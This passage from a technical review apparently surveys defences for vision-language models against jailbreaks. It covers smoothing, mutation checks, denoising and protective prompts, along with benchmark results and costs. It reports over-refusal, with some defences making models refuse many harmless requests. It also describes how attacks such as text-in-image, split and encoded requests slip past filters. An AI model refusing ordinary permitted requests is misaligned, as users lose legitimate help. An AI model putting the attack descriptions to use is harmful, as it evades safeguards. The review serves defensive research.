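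Its instability assumption concerns a patch of *m* by *n* pixels. If a mask removes at least a share *q* of those pixels, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The defender doesn't know where the patch is and has to mask the whole image, so Sun and colleagues also assume that masking the rest lowers this probability by at most μ. The chance *a* that the attack fails on one copy is then bounded by

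*a* ≥ (1 − ε − μ) · Pr(the mask removes at least *qmn* of the patch's pixels),

and the chance that the vote defeats the attack is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *a*ᵗ(1 − *a*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*.

The bound is very sensitive to how *p* compares with *q*. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, with *q* = 10% and ε and μ both 0.05, masking 10% of the image removes enough of the patch only about half the time. The bound on *a* is then 0.46, and a vote of nine copies has a guaranteed success rate of only about 40%. Masking 12% raises the bound on *a* to 0.90 and the guarantee to about 99.9%.

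Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with 300 patches that had worked on the undefended model. With ten copies of each image, the attack success rate was below 5%, and with enough masking it was close to zero. The answer matched the one for the original image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. The method guarantees only that the attack fails, not that the answer is accurate.

The vote also relies on information that a real defender doesn't have. SmoothVLM's judge decides whether an answer was compromised by comparing it with the text the attacker wanted the model to produce. Without that text, a defender would have to group the answers by meaning or have the judge look for harm in general, and the judge's mistakes would then weaken the guarantee.

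### Following the majority or flagging one odd answer

Suppose an attack fails on each copy independently with probability 0.7. The chance that it fails on at least five of nine copies is

Σ C(9, *t*) 0.7ᵗ 0.3⁹⁻ᵗ = 0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90.

Voting across copies of an input amplifies whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy. If an attack fails on each copy with probability 0.7, the vote defeats it 90% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the vote defeats it only 27% of the time, and adding more copies lowers the rate further.

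JailGuard, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses a far more sensitive rule, under which one answer that differs enough from the others can flag the input. If an attack survives each of eight copies with probability *s*, at least one copy breaks it with probability 1 − *s*⁸.

| Chance that the attack survives a copy | A majority of nine defeats it | One odd answer in eight flags it |
|---|---|---|
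| 0.3 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 57% |
| 0.99 | almost never | 8% |

The last column assumes that JailGuard also catches attacks that fail on all eight copies. Its refusal rule does this for most jailbreaks but not for prompt injections. An injection that works on only one copy in ten would fail on all eight 43% of the time, and JailGuard would then let through the original image, on which the injection still works.

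The sensitive rule also causes more false alarms. If each copy of a harmless input has a 2% chance of producing an odd answer, the chance that at least one of eight copies does so is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. JailGuard's measured false alarm rate on images, 20.7%, is what we would expect if just under 3% of copies produced odd answers. A majority vote would almost never be wrong at such rates, because at least five of the nine answers would have to be odd.

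### Copies that share a weakness

These calculations treat the copies as independent. This can be reasonable for a single image, because the defence draws each mask separately, but not when the failure rate is an average over many different attacks. Suppose 70% of attacks fail on every copy and the other 30% fail on none. The average failure rate is still 0.7, but a vote of nine copies defeats 70% of the attacks instead of 90%, and adding more copies would not change this.

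The rule about odd answers has the same problem. If half the attacks survive a copy with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.99, the average is 0.745. Putting that average into the formula gives a detection rate of about 90%. The true rate is 54%, because the check misses nearly all the attacks in the more robust half.

Research on repeated attempts at mathematics problems gives a way to express the loss. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the formula

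*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts and *N*_eff is the number of independent votes they are worth. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes a proof of the underlying point, that the uncertainty in the vote share levels off above zero when errors are correlated. Neither study measured ρ for altered images, so the right value for SmoothVLM or JailGuard is unknown.

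### Do attacks really break?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested SmoothLLM's assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success did not drop to zero after a certain number of changed characters but declined gradually. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success(*k*) = 0.165 e^(−0.112*k*) + 0.043.

The curve gives an attack success rate of about 10% when ten characters are changed, and its constant term keeps the rate from ever falling below about 4%. The revised guarantee therefore allows an attack to succeed with probability ε after *k* changes, much as SmoothVLM's does.

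A defender still has to estimate ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the average success rate across a collection of attacks, although their definition applies to each attack separately. An average of 5% could mean that every attack works on one copy in twenty, or that one attack in twenty works on every copy. The guarantee holds for all the attacks only in the first case. The attacks in the collection also weren't designed with the defence in mind.

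Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on 100 public jailbreaks written in fluent language, whose meaning survives a few changed letters. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. On Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%, so a user who relied on the guarantee would have been less safe than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the misspellings made the requests look less like those Phi-4 had learned to refuse.

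The image version has a similar gap. Blacking out a tenth of the pixels leaves large printed words readable, so a text-in-image attack can survive in nearly every copy without any special design. An attacker can also search for a patch that works on average across many random masks. Sun and colleagues tried this and their patches failed, but the failure of their search doesn't prove that no such patch exists. They also say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to attacks that spread small changes over the whole image.

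### A guarantee for small changes to the whole image

Smoothing can also give a guarantee without assuming that attacks are fragile. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, did this for LLaVA 1.6. Their method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of the image and leaves the user's text unchanged. A second model labels each answer as harmful or harmless. If an answer is harmless with probability *p* > 1/2, the majority provably stays harmless under every change to the image shorter than

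*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. At the study's setting of σ = 0.5, a *p* of 0.99 gives *R* ≈ 1.16. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 produces a change of length 1.52, which is more than *R*, and an attack of 16/255 can have a length of 24. Using more noisy copies doesn't help much. The defender can only estimate *p* from a sample, and even if 10,000 copies all gave harmless answers, the proven radius would be about 1.6 at the study's confidence level. With 100 copies, Seferis and colleagues got about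 half the radius they got with 10,000. For one of the four requests whose results they plotted, they could prove nothing, because most of the model's answers to the noisy copies were harmful.

The guarantee holds even if the judge makes mistakes, as long as it errs less than half the time and equally often on harmful and harmless answers. Real judges may not meet the second condition. If a judge never misjudges a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones, a model that answers harmlessly 40% of the time will appear to do so 58% of the time, and the method would certify it.

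No certificate yet covers the image, the text and the model's generation of an answer together. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such end-to-end certification as still challenging and notes that existing methods most naturally fit single components, such as the vision encoder.

### DiffPure's theorem

The formal argument for denoising is about distributions of images, not votes. Let *p*ₜ be the distribution of clean images after DiffPure has added noise up to level *t*, and *q*ₜ the distribution of attacked images at the same level. Nie and colleagues proved that

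∂*D*_KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)/∂*t* ≤ 0,

with equality only when the distributions are the same. Adding noise therefore always brings clean and attacked images closer together. If they became identical, the diffusion model would turn both into the same range of cleaned images, and the attack would have no effect.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. For a single image and its attacked version, the divergence can be worked out directly. If the attacker's change is δ and α is the quantity that sets how much of the image remains, as in DiffPure's mixing formula, the divergence is

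α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)).

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a change of 8/255 at every pixel and the noise level *t*\* = 0.1, this comes to about 52. Two distributions that far apart hardly overlap, so someone who knew δ could tell the noisy clean image from the noisy attacked one almost without error, even though the noise hides the change at any single pixel. Information about the change remains spread across the image, and the theorem does not rule out that the diffusion model will restore some of it.

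Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the cleaned image *x̂* and the original *x*. With high probability,

‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · *C*₁ + γ*C*₂,

where γ grows with the amount of noise, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ don't depend on it. The attacker's whole change remains in the bound, and the other two terms only add to it. The bound is lowest when γ is zero, which means not cleaning the image at all. It explains why too much noise is harmful but doesn't prove that any amount helps.

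*ADBM* (2024) introduces a purifier with a stronger result. If its training error goes to zero, so does the expected distance between the cleaned image and the original. However, a low training error is evidence only about attacks like those in the training data. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because perturbation attacks work by making tiny changes to an image that can completely change a model's answer.

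Some evidence suggests that DiffPure's theorem doesn't describe the main reason purifiers work. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers without the protection that randomness gives them. It concludes that they mostly rely on random variation to disrupt the attacker's search, and that their ability to remove a perturbation can be weak. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), robustness fell to 16.8% in that kind of test.

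### Limits on any filter

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite an input before the model sees it. It applies if the filter leaves every safe input unchanged and is continuous, so that similar inputs stay similar. When a series of safe inputs approaches the borderline between safe and unsafe, the filter changes none of them, so by continuity it can't change the borderline input either. Under further conditions, some inputs beyond the borderline also stay unsafe after filtering. This limit matters most for denoising, which is meant to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged. It may not apply to a mutation check, because rejecting an input is not a continuous change.

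*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof constructs such a model, which may behave quite unlike a real one, so it doesn't show that any existing product is impossible to filter. The result also doesn't apply to a mutation check that runs the protected model itself on every copy.

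### Protective prompts

Protective prompts have no guarantee comparable to those for smoothing. The closest formal result is negative, and it concerns text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component,

*P* = *w* *P*₋ + (1 − *w*) *P*₊,

where *w* is the initial weight of the bad component *P*₋. Every sentence typical of *P*₋ in the input raises that component's weight, and a protective prompt lowers it. If the two components are different enough, and *w* is not exactly zero, a long enough attack can always outweigh the prompt. The length that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt.

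An experiment on Llama 2 used a version of the model trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for *P*₋. The resulting estimates imply that an attacker would need about 1.5 more sentences for each additional protective sentence. In practice, the protective prompt tested delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. The theorem doesn't guarantee even this delay, because it gives an attack length that is sufficient, and a shorter attack might also work.

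A statistical guarantee is possible for a prompt with a narrower job, such as instructing a separate model to judge whether an input is an attack. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses labelled examples to certify a limit on the share of attacks that such a judge misses. The same kind of reasoning could apply to a protective prompt or any other filter. For example, if a filter stops all 300 attacks in a random sample, its true failure rate on such attacks is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the examples. The certificate can fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, and it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the prompt.

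## Independent benchmarks that run the defences side by side

Two benchmarks, *MMJ-Bench* and *OmniSafeBench-MM*, run a mutation check (JailGuard), a detector that uses denoising (CIDER) and protective prompts side by side. They are more independent than the developers' own tests, but not fully independent. Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang worked on both CIDER and *MMJ-Bench*, and Xiaojun Jia, Tianlin Li and Yihao Huang worked on both JailGuard and *OmniSafeBench-MM*.

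### MMJ-Bench

In 2024, *MMJ-Bench* tested six open models on 200 harmful requests: two versions each of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, plus Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. Three of the attacks, FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and Hades, put harmful content into the picture as words or scenes. The others were perturbation attacks: the one by Qi and colleagues at three strengths, ImgJP, and AttackVLM, which uses repeated queries to find its perturbation. JailGuard and CIDER only detect attacks, so the model was made to refuse whenever either detected one. A classifier from the HarmBench project judged the answers.

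The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models. A dash means that the team did not run that combination.

| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | AdaShield, fixed prompt | AdaShield, adaptive | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25% | 12% | 3% | 1% | – |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22% | 12% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Hades | 26% | 16% | 7% | 3% | – |
| Qi and colleagues, limit 16/255 | 37% | 24% | – | – | 4% |
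| Qi and colleagues, limit 64/255 | 37% | 27% | – | – | 12% |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit | 40% | 26% | – | – | 3% |
| ImgJP | 42% | 21% | – | – | 3% |
| AttackVLM | 38% | 20% | – | – | – |

AdaShield and CIDER each faced only the kind of attack their developers had in mind, while JailGuard faced everything. Even so, JailGuard let through at least twice as many attacks as the specialist in every row where the two met. (A fourth defence, VLGuard, was among the best two against every attack, but it retrains the model and isn't an input filter.)

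The team suggests that JailGuard did badly because it relies on the protected model's own refusals. JailGuard flagged 63% to 87% of the attacks on Qwen-VL, the model that resisted best without a defence, but only 27% to 46% of those on LLaVA-1.5. CIDER's developers had found a similar spread between models. The team also put JailGuard at a disadvantage by using rotation as the only image alteration. In a test by JailGuard's developers, rotation alone caught fewer attacks than the default mix of alterations.

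Chen and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that JailGuard outperforms mainstream defences. This agrees with the JailGuard developers' test on MiniGPT-4, but not with the ranking in *MMJ-Bench*.

CIDER's results support using denoising to detect perturbations, but they provide little evidence about whether cleaning an image makes the answer safe. Harmful requests sent with a blank image succeeded 40% of the time on average, about as often as requests sent with a perturbed one. The team had computed many of the perturbations on a different model from the one under attack, which may have weakened them. The perturbations clearly mattered only on InstructBLIP, where they raised success from 11% with a blank image to between 27% and 48%. Removing the perturbations completely would therefore have barely changed the averages in the table. CIDER changed them a great deal because it refuses when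 it detects an attack.

The team used MM-Vet scores to measure the effect on harmless tasks.

| Model | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 24.7 |

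JailGuard and CIDER each lowered the models' scores by more than a third on average. JailGuard barely affected LLaVA's score but cut MiniGPT-4's by at least three quarters. AdaShield had almost no effect on the average, though it halved the score of LLaVA-1.5, on which its developers had reported hardly any loss. Its safety prompt also raised LLaVA-1.6's score by nearly seven points for no obvious reason, so some of these changes may just reflect variation between runs.

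### OmniSafeBench-MM

All six models in that comparison are now very old and had weak safety training. OmniSafeBench-MM, published by Jia and colleagues in December 2025, includes a test of 13 filters on GPT-4o, which refuses harmful requests far more reliably than those models. Some of the filters check the model's answer instead of its input. The success rates use the benchmark's strict standard, under which a vague answer doesn't count as a success.

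The test used four attacks. FigStep shows the model the request as words in a picture. CS-DJ crowds the picture with images that distract the model from the harmful content. MML encodes the request and has the model decode it. HIMRD splits the request between the picture and the text so that neither part alone reveals its purpose.

| Defence on GPT-4o | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
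| None | 9.67% | 23.00% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| AdaShield, fixed prompt | 1.27% | 9.07% | 37.93% | 1.40% |
| JailGuard | 9.13% | 3.13% | 56.13% | 10.07% |
| CIDER | 9.20% | 3.20% | 55.47% | 10.13% |
| UniGuard | 6.33% | 3.53% | 49.53% | 3.87% |
| DPS | 3.13% | 10.47% | 42.13% | 5.00% |

None of these attacks uses a pixel perturbation. Jia and colleagues ran perturbation attacks only on an undefended MiniGPT-4, so the table tests denoising only against attacks it wasn't designed to stop. CIDER looks for fragile pixel patterns and, as expected, stopped only about 5% of the FigStep attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

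AdaShield's fixed prompt stopped almost nine tenths of the FigStep and HIMRD attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It wasn't written for HIMRD, which splits a request between the picture and the text to keep the model from considering them together. The prompt probably still works because it instructs the model to consider both together.

CS-DJ is the only attack that JailGuard and CIDER handled well, each stopping about 86% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The crowded collages it uses probably change more than ordinary photographs when a filter alters or denoises them, so the defences may have reacted to the unusual images rather than to the attack. Testing harmless collages would have settled the question, but the published comparison reports only attack success, not false alarm rates.

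MML defeated all three approaches. A clearly encoded message survives small alterations, so JailGuard and CIDER had almost no effect, and two thirds of the successful attacks still worked with AdaShield's prompt. MLLM-Protector cut the success rate to 0.27% by checking the model's answer, which is in plain language because the model has already decoded the request. QGuard, a separate model that vets the input, did equally well at 0.13%, so encoded attacks can also be caught at the input. But without false alarm rates, it is unclear whether QGuard detects the harmful content or flags anything encoded.

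JailGuard performed poorly on GPT-4o, which seems to contradict its high detection rate on the similar GPT-4V in the CIDER study. Both results can be right, because the GPT-4V rate may include many attacks that would have failed anyway. The attacks that succeed on a well-trained model may be the ones that work reliably, in which case JailGuard's eight answers agree and contain no refusals.

### FlowGuard's comparison

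A third comparison comes from developers promoting their own defence. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a detector called FlowGuard. It collects the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer three times: from the text alone, from the image alone with a neutral prompt, and from both together. The three sets of probabilities are typically related in certain ways when a question is harmless, and FlowGuard flags inputs that depart from those patterns.

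They compared it with CIDER and the plain sentence UniGuard uses to discourage harmful content, but not with JailGuard or AdaShield. The figures are attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 for requests from MM-SafetyBench.

| Attack | No defence | UniGuard's sentence | CIDER | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 38.2% | 14.8% | 32.6% | 3.2% |
| FigStep | 84.0% | 68.1% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| Perturbation by Qi and colleagues | 51.0% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
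| UMK (joint changes to image and text) | 96.0% | 82.4% | 21.8% | 8.7% |
| CBSC (words encoded as colours) | 94.8% | 80.7% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

FlowGuard's lead calls for caution because its developers ran the test. The comparison between CIDER and the protective sentence is more trustworthy, since Yeon and colleagues had less stake in which of the two did better. The sentence stopped 61% of the successful direct requests but only 19% of the successful FigStep attacks and 13% of the successful perturbation attacks. A general reminder evidently helps little when the problem is in the image. AdaShield did much better against FigStep in the other two benchmarks, probably in large part because it tells the model to inspect the image.

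The two defences also did the most harm on different kinds of honest requests. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive, the protective prompt lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 82.1% to 65.4%, and CIDER lowered it to 76.8%. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, many blurred or badly framed, the prompt lowered accuracy by less than a point, while CIDER lowered it from 56.2% to 35.2%.

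### How much credit a filter deserves

When a system with a filter refuses a harmful request, either the filter or the model may have been responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published a way to separate the two in August 2026. They studied guard models, which read an input and either block it or pass it on unchanged. When a guard blocks a request, the user receives a fixed refusal message and the protected model never answers. Counting exact copies of that message therefore gives the guard's blocks. A judge model then counts refusals among the remaining answers, and

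guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals).

They applied this to WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open multimodal models, InternVL3 and Pixtral. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard reads | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in the image | 0 | all | 0% |
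| The encoded request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request before encoding | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can't occur in real use, because a defender who could read the plain request would not be facing an encoded attack. But an evaluator can create it by accident, since test collections often store the plain request next to the encoded one. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of several other projects and found that this mistake would be easy to make, but they found no published results inflated by it.

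In their own tests, the mistake had a large effect on the results for ECSO, the defence that has the model check its own answer for harm. When ECSO had access to the plain request, it appeared to cut the success rate of one encoded attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points. When it received only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Jia and colleagues define input filters as receiving the attacker's version, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a defence's published settings don't record which text it actually received.

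The guard's share still doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Measuring that requires sending the same requests to the model without the guard. GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that also reads images, blocked 99 of 100 requests printed in images on InternVL3 and 98 of 100 on Pixtral. This lowered attack success from 8% to 0% on InternVL3, but from 60% to 2% on Pixtral.

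The study didn't include JailGuard, but the same reasoning explains some of its detection rates in *MMJ-Bench*. JailGuard flagged 85% of the ImgJP attacks on Qwen-VL. Only 11% of all the ImgJP attacks on that model had worked without a defence, and JailGuard lowered that success rate to 4.5%. So at least 74 of every 85 attacks it flagged would probably have failed anyway.

Protective prompts and purifiers don't produce refusal messages of their own, so measuring their effect requires comparing the model with and without them. Zhang and colleagues tested one protective prompt, SAGE, which tells the model to look for hidden harm before it answers. On GPT-4o mini, an attack that rewrites requests in logical notation succeeded 53% of the time without SAGE and 5% with it. But SAGE also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 4% to 59%, so much of the protection may come from refusing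 requests indiscriminately.

SAGE's protection didn't always extend to images. With SAGE in the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, the logic attack succeeded 7% of the time. Adding a picture of the same text raised that to 43%, although the picture had not helped the attack when SAGE was absent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the picture changed the result by at most three percentage points. Tests of a protective prompt therefore need to include harmful text in the image as well as in the typed request.

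They also tested SemanticSmooth, a text defence related to mutation checks, which has the model answer several paraphrases of the prompt and selects an answer by majority vote. On InternVL3, it cut the success rate of an attack disguised as a programming exercise from 57% to 2%. It worked about equally well whether its internal judge was given the plain request or the encoded one, because the paraphrasing itself disrupted the attack. It reduced the logic attack's success rate only from 39% to 30%.

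### Why the results differ, and which defence suits which attack

Benchmarks disagree partly because of their judges. In *MMJ-Bench*, GPT-4 judged 84% of FigStep's attempts against the undefended LLaVA-1.5 successful, while the HarmBench classifier judged 50.5% successful on the same answers. The team suspects that GPT-4 counts any description of the harmful words in the picture as a success, whereas the classifier looks for an answer to the request. The two judges mostly agreed on perturbation attacks. The choice of judge can therefore decide whether text-in-image attacks or perturbations look more dangerous.

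Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same stored answers and got success rates that differed by a factor of two to four. But all four judges agreed on the direction of the effect under test, so ranking defences within one benchmark is more reliable than comparing percentages from two benchmarks.

CIDER stopped 81% of otherwise successful FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5 in the FlowGuard comparison, but 5% on GPT-4o in OmniSafeBench-MM. The gap was similar for ECSO (88% and 14%) and for Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier (95% and 3%). Differences between the judges alone can't explain these results. GPT-4o refuses most FigStep requests by itself, and the ones it still answers may be too subtle for other detectors as well. The two benchmarks also used different collections of requests.

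CIDER may have had a further advantage in the FlowGuard comparison. Yeon and colleagues describe using the lowest match between the text and any denoised image, whereas CIDER's developers measure how much the match drops after denoising. Under Yeon and colleagues' rule, an image that never matched the text well can trigger an alarm even if denoising changes nothing.

For requests printed in a picture, the evidence favours a protective prompt that tells the model to inspect the image. AdaShield's fixed prompt did well on both the old open models and GPT-4o, and OmniSafeBench-MM extends this finding to requests split between image and text. For perturbations, CIDER has the best results of the three approaches, but those results all come from open models, and it blocks many harmless requests. JailGuard covers the widest range of attacks but beat AdaShield only on CS-DJ, where it did no better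 than CIDER. None of the three works well against encoded requests like those in MML, where checking the model's answer worked far better.

Since attackers can choose their method, a service would need more than one of these filters. None of the benchmarks ran AdaShield and CIDER together, so their combined protection and false alarms are unknown. The benchmarks also didn't test either filter against adaptive attacks.

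## What the defences cost in generations, time and false alarms

A filter in front of a public service runs on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. The extra generations, delay and false alarms it causes therefore depend mostly on how it handles harmless requests.

### What each defence adds to one request

A protective prompt adds only input tokens. A model processes its input in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, so a short prompt adds little time.

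Denoising adds a cleaning pass for each image. Blurring or JPEG compression takes almost no computation, but a diffusion model runs a large network once per step, and DiffPure-VLM uses between 50 and 150 steps. The added time doesn't depend on the length of the answer. An agent that takes a new screenshot after every click has to clean each one, and cleaning web pages or text-heavy images also reduces accuracy.

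A mutation check requires the model to generate a full answer for each mutated copy of the input. With *N* copies and an average of *a* tokens per answer, this adds about *Na* tokens to those needed to answer the original input. JailGuard makes eight copies by default, so the model generates nine answers instead of one.

### The price of eight answers

In tests of JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues used about 450 tokens per altered copy. Eight copies took 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Each answer took one to two seconds. A service that runs its own model can process the eight copies as one batch, which keeps the total wait at one to two seconds but needs more memory. MiniGPT-4 occupied 15.68 GB, and each image with its instruction needed another 0.49 GB. A batch of eight added 3.95 GB, increasing memory use by 25.2% over the model alone.

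Batching shortens the wait without reducing the computation, and not every deployment uses it. When Azov and colleagues reran JailGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median check took about 12.9 seconds. That is 1.6 seconds per answer if the eight answers were generated one after another, so the two measurements may differ only in batching.

Answers of a few hundred tokens are short by current standards. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. If it uses 5,000 tokens per answer, eight copies need 40,000 extra tokens, at least ten times what Zhang and colleagues measured. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the check would cost 40 cents and the original answer 5 cents. A batch also takes as long as its longest answer. Cutting the copies' answers short wouldn't help much, because JailGuard compares final answers, which come after the reasoning.

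Users may notice the delay even when batching works well. Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it, but a service that waits for JailGuard's verdict can't show the first word until the model has finished answering all eight copies.

An attacker can also increase the computing load on purpose. *ChronoPatch* (2026) presents an attack that alters a small part of an image so that models write much longer answers. Response times rose by 41% to 293%, depending on the model and the image collection, and InternVL3's answers came close to the limit of 1,024 tokens. If the effect survives JailGuard's alterations, the service has to generate nine long answers. The alterations may also break the attack, and a cap on answer length would limit the damage.

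### Delay and over-refusal in a text-only test

*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures delay, refusals and protection together for 16 defences. The tests used only text, so the results don't cover images. The defences ran in an agent that used either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3.5-4B to answer. Qwen3.5-4B is a small model that wrote about 1,000 reasoning tokens per request. Two of the defences, the self-reminder and ICD, are protective prompts. ICD adds examples of safe behaviour. SmoothLLM is the closest to a mutation check, since it also has the model answer many altered copies of each prompt.

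| Defence | Time, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Jailbreak success, Llama | Time, Qwen | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 s | 8.0% | 34.0% | 72.4 s | 2.4% |
| Self-reminder | 14.7 s | 22.0% | 6.4% | 67.4 s | 4.8% |
| ICD | 13.3 s | 7.2% | 20.2% | 79.3 s | 7.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 59.3 s | 10.0% | 20.0% | 824.8 s | 10.0% |

Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused fully or in part. XSTest is designed to expose exaggerated caution, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Jailbreak success is the average over nine attacks.

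The times understate SmoothLLM's effect because they include about nine seconds in which a separate model decides whether to use a tool. With SmoothLLM, the final answer alone took about 12 times as long on Llama and 13 times as long on Qwen. The token totals understate the effect even more. On Llama, the total rose only from 298 to 372, probably because it leaves out most of SmoothLLM's copies of the prompt.

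The self-reminder added about 23 tokens on Llama and no meaningful delay, and it stopped many more jailbreaks than SmoothLLM did. But Llama refused 55 of the 250 harmless prompts with the reminder, compared with 20 without it. On Qwen the number rose only from 6 to 12. ICD left over-refusal about the same on Llama but tripled it on Qwen.

Protective prompts can make reasoning models generate more text. ICD added 470 tokens per request on Qwen, and more than half of them were extra reasoning, not the examples in the prompt.

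A defence that rejects every prompt looks efficient because the model doesn't have to generate any answers. A classifier called Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak in the test and used less than half as many tokens on Llama as having no defence, but it also rejected all 250 harmless prompts.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million image requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and JailGuard performs as it did in its developers' test, where it caught 353 of 400 attacks and flagged 124 of 600 harmless inputs (20.7%). The check would flag

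1,000 × 353/400 ≈ 880 attacks and 999,000 × 124/600 ≈ 206,000 harmless inputs.

If one request in a thousand were an attack, only about 0.4% of the flagged inputs would be attacks, compared with a precision of 74% in the test. Refusing everything flagged would turn away one honest request in five. Having people review each flagged input for one minute would take more than 3,400 hours. Even if one request in a hundred were an attack, precision would be only about 4%.

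The extra answers matter less when the model is cheap. A million checks at one cent each cost $10,000, or about $11 per attack caught. With the reasoning model above, the same checks would cost $400,000, or about $450 per attack caught.

JailGuard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one harmless input in 1,100, for half of the inputs it flags to be attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate this low would take about 3,400 harmless inputs, even if it flagged none of them. That is a larger test than most papers run.

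### Fewer copies, other models, fewer inputs

Using fewer copies saves tokens and reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Zhang and colleagues varied *N* from 2 to 32 on samples of 200 image inputs and 1,000 text inputs. With the default mix of alterations, recall rose from 60% to 100% on images and from 66% to 100% on text. For most types of alteration, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, then fell as false alarms increased. Zhang and colleagues recommend eight copies, or four to six when resources are short.

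If just under 3% of copies of harmless images produce an odd answer, as JailGuard's false alarm rate suggests, four copies would cause false alarms on about 11% of harmless images and 32 copies on about 60%. The best number of copies also depends on how common attacks are. About 40% of the inputs in JailGuard's collection were attacks, so catching more of them could outweigh the extra false alarms. When one input in a thousand is an attack, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, so each additional copy makes accuracy worse. A service would then do better to choose the number of copies by deciding how many harmless requests it is willing to block, and accept the recall that this limit allows, than to choose it by accuracy.

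A smaller model could answer the copies with less computation. Zhang and colleagues propose this but did not test it, and they warn that detection may be worse if the model has weak safety training. Their test with a stronger model, GPT-4o, used only attacks, so it can't show whether the better detection came with more or fewer false alarms. Using any model other than the protected one, whether smaller or stronger, could also let perturbation attacks through. An image tuned to the protected model may fail on every copy that a different model answers, in which case the answers would agree and the check would not flag the image.

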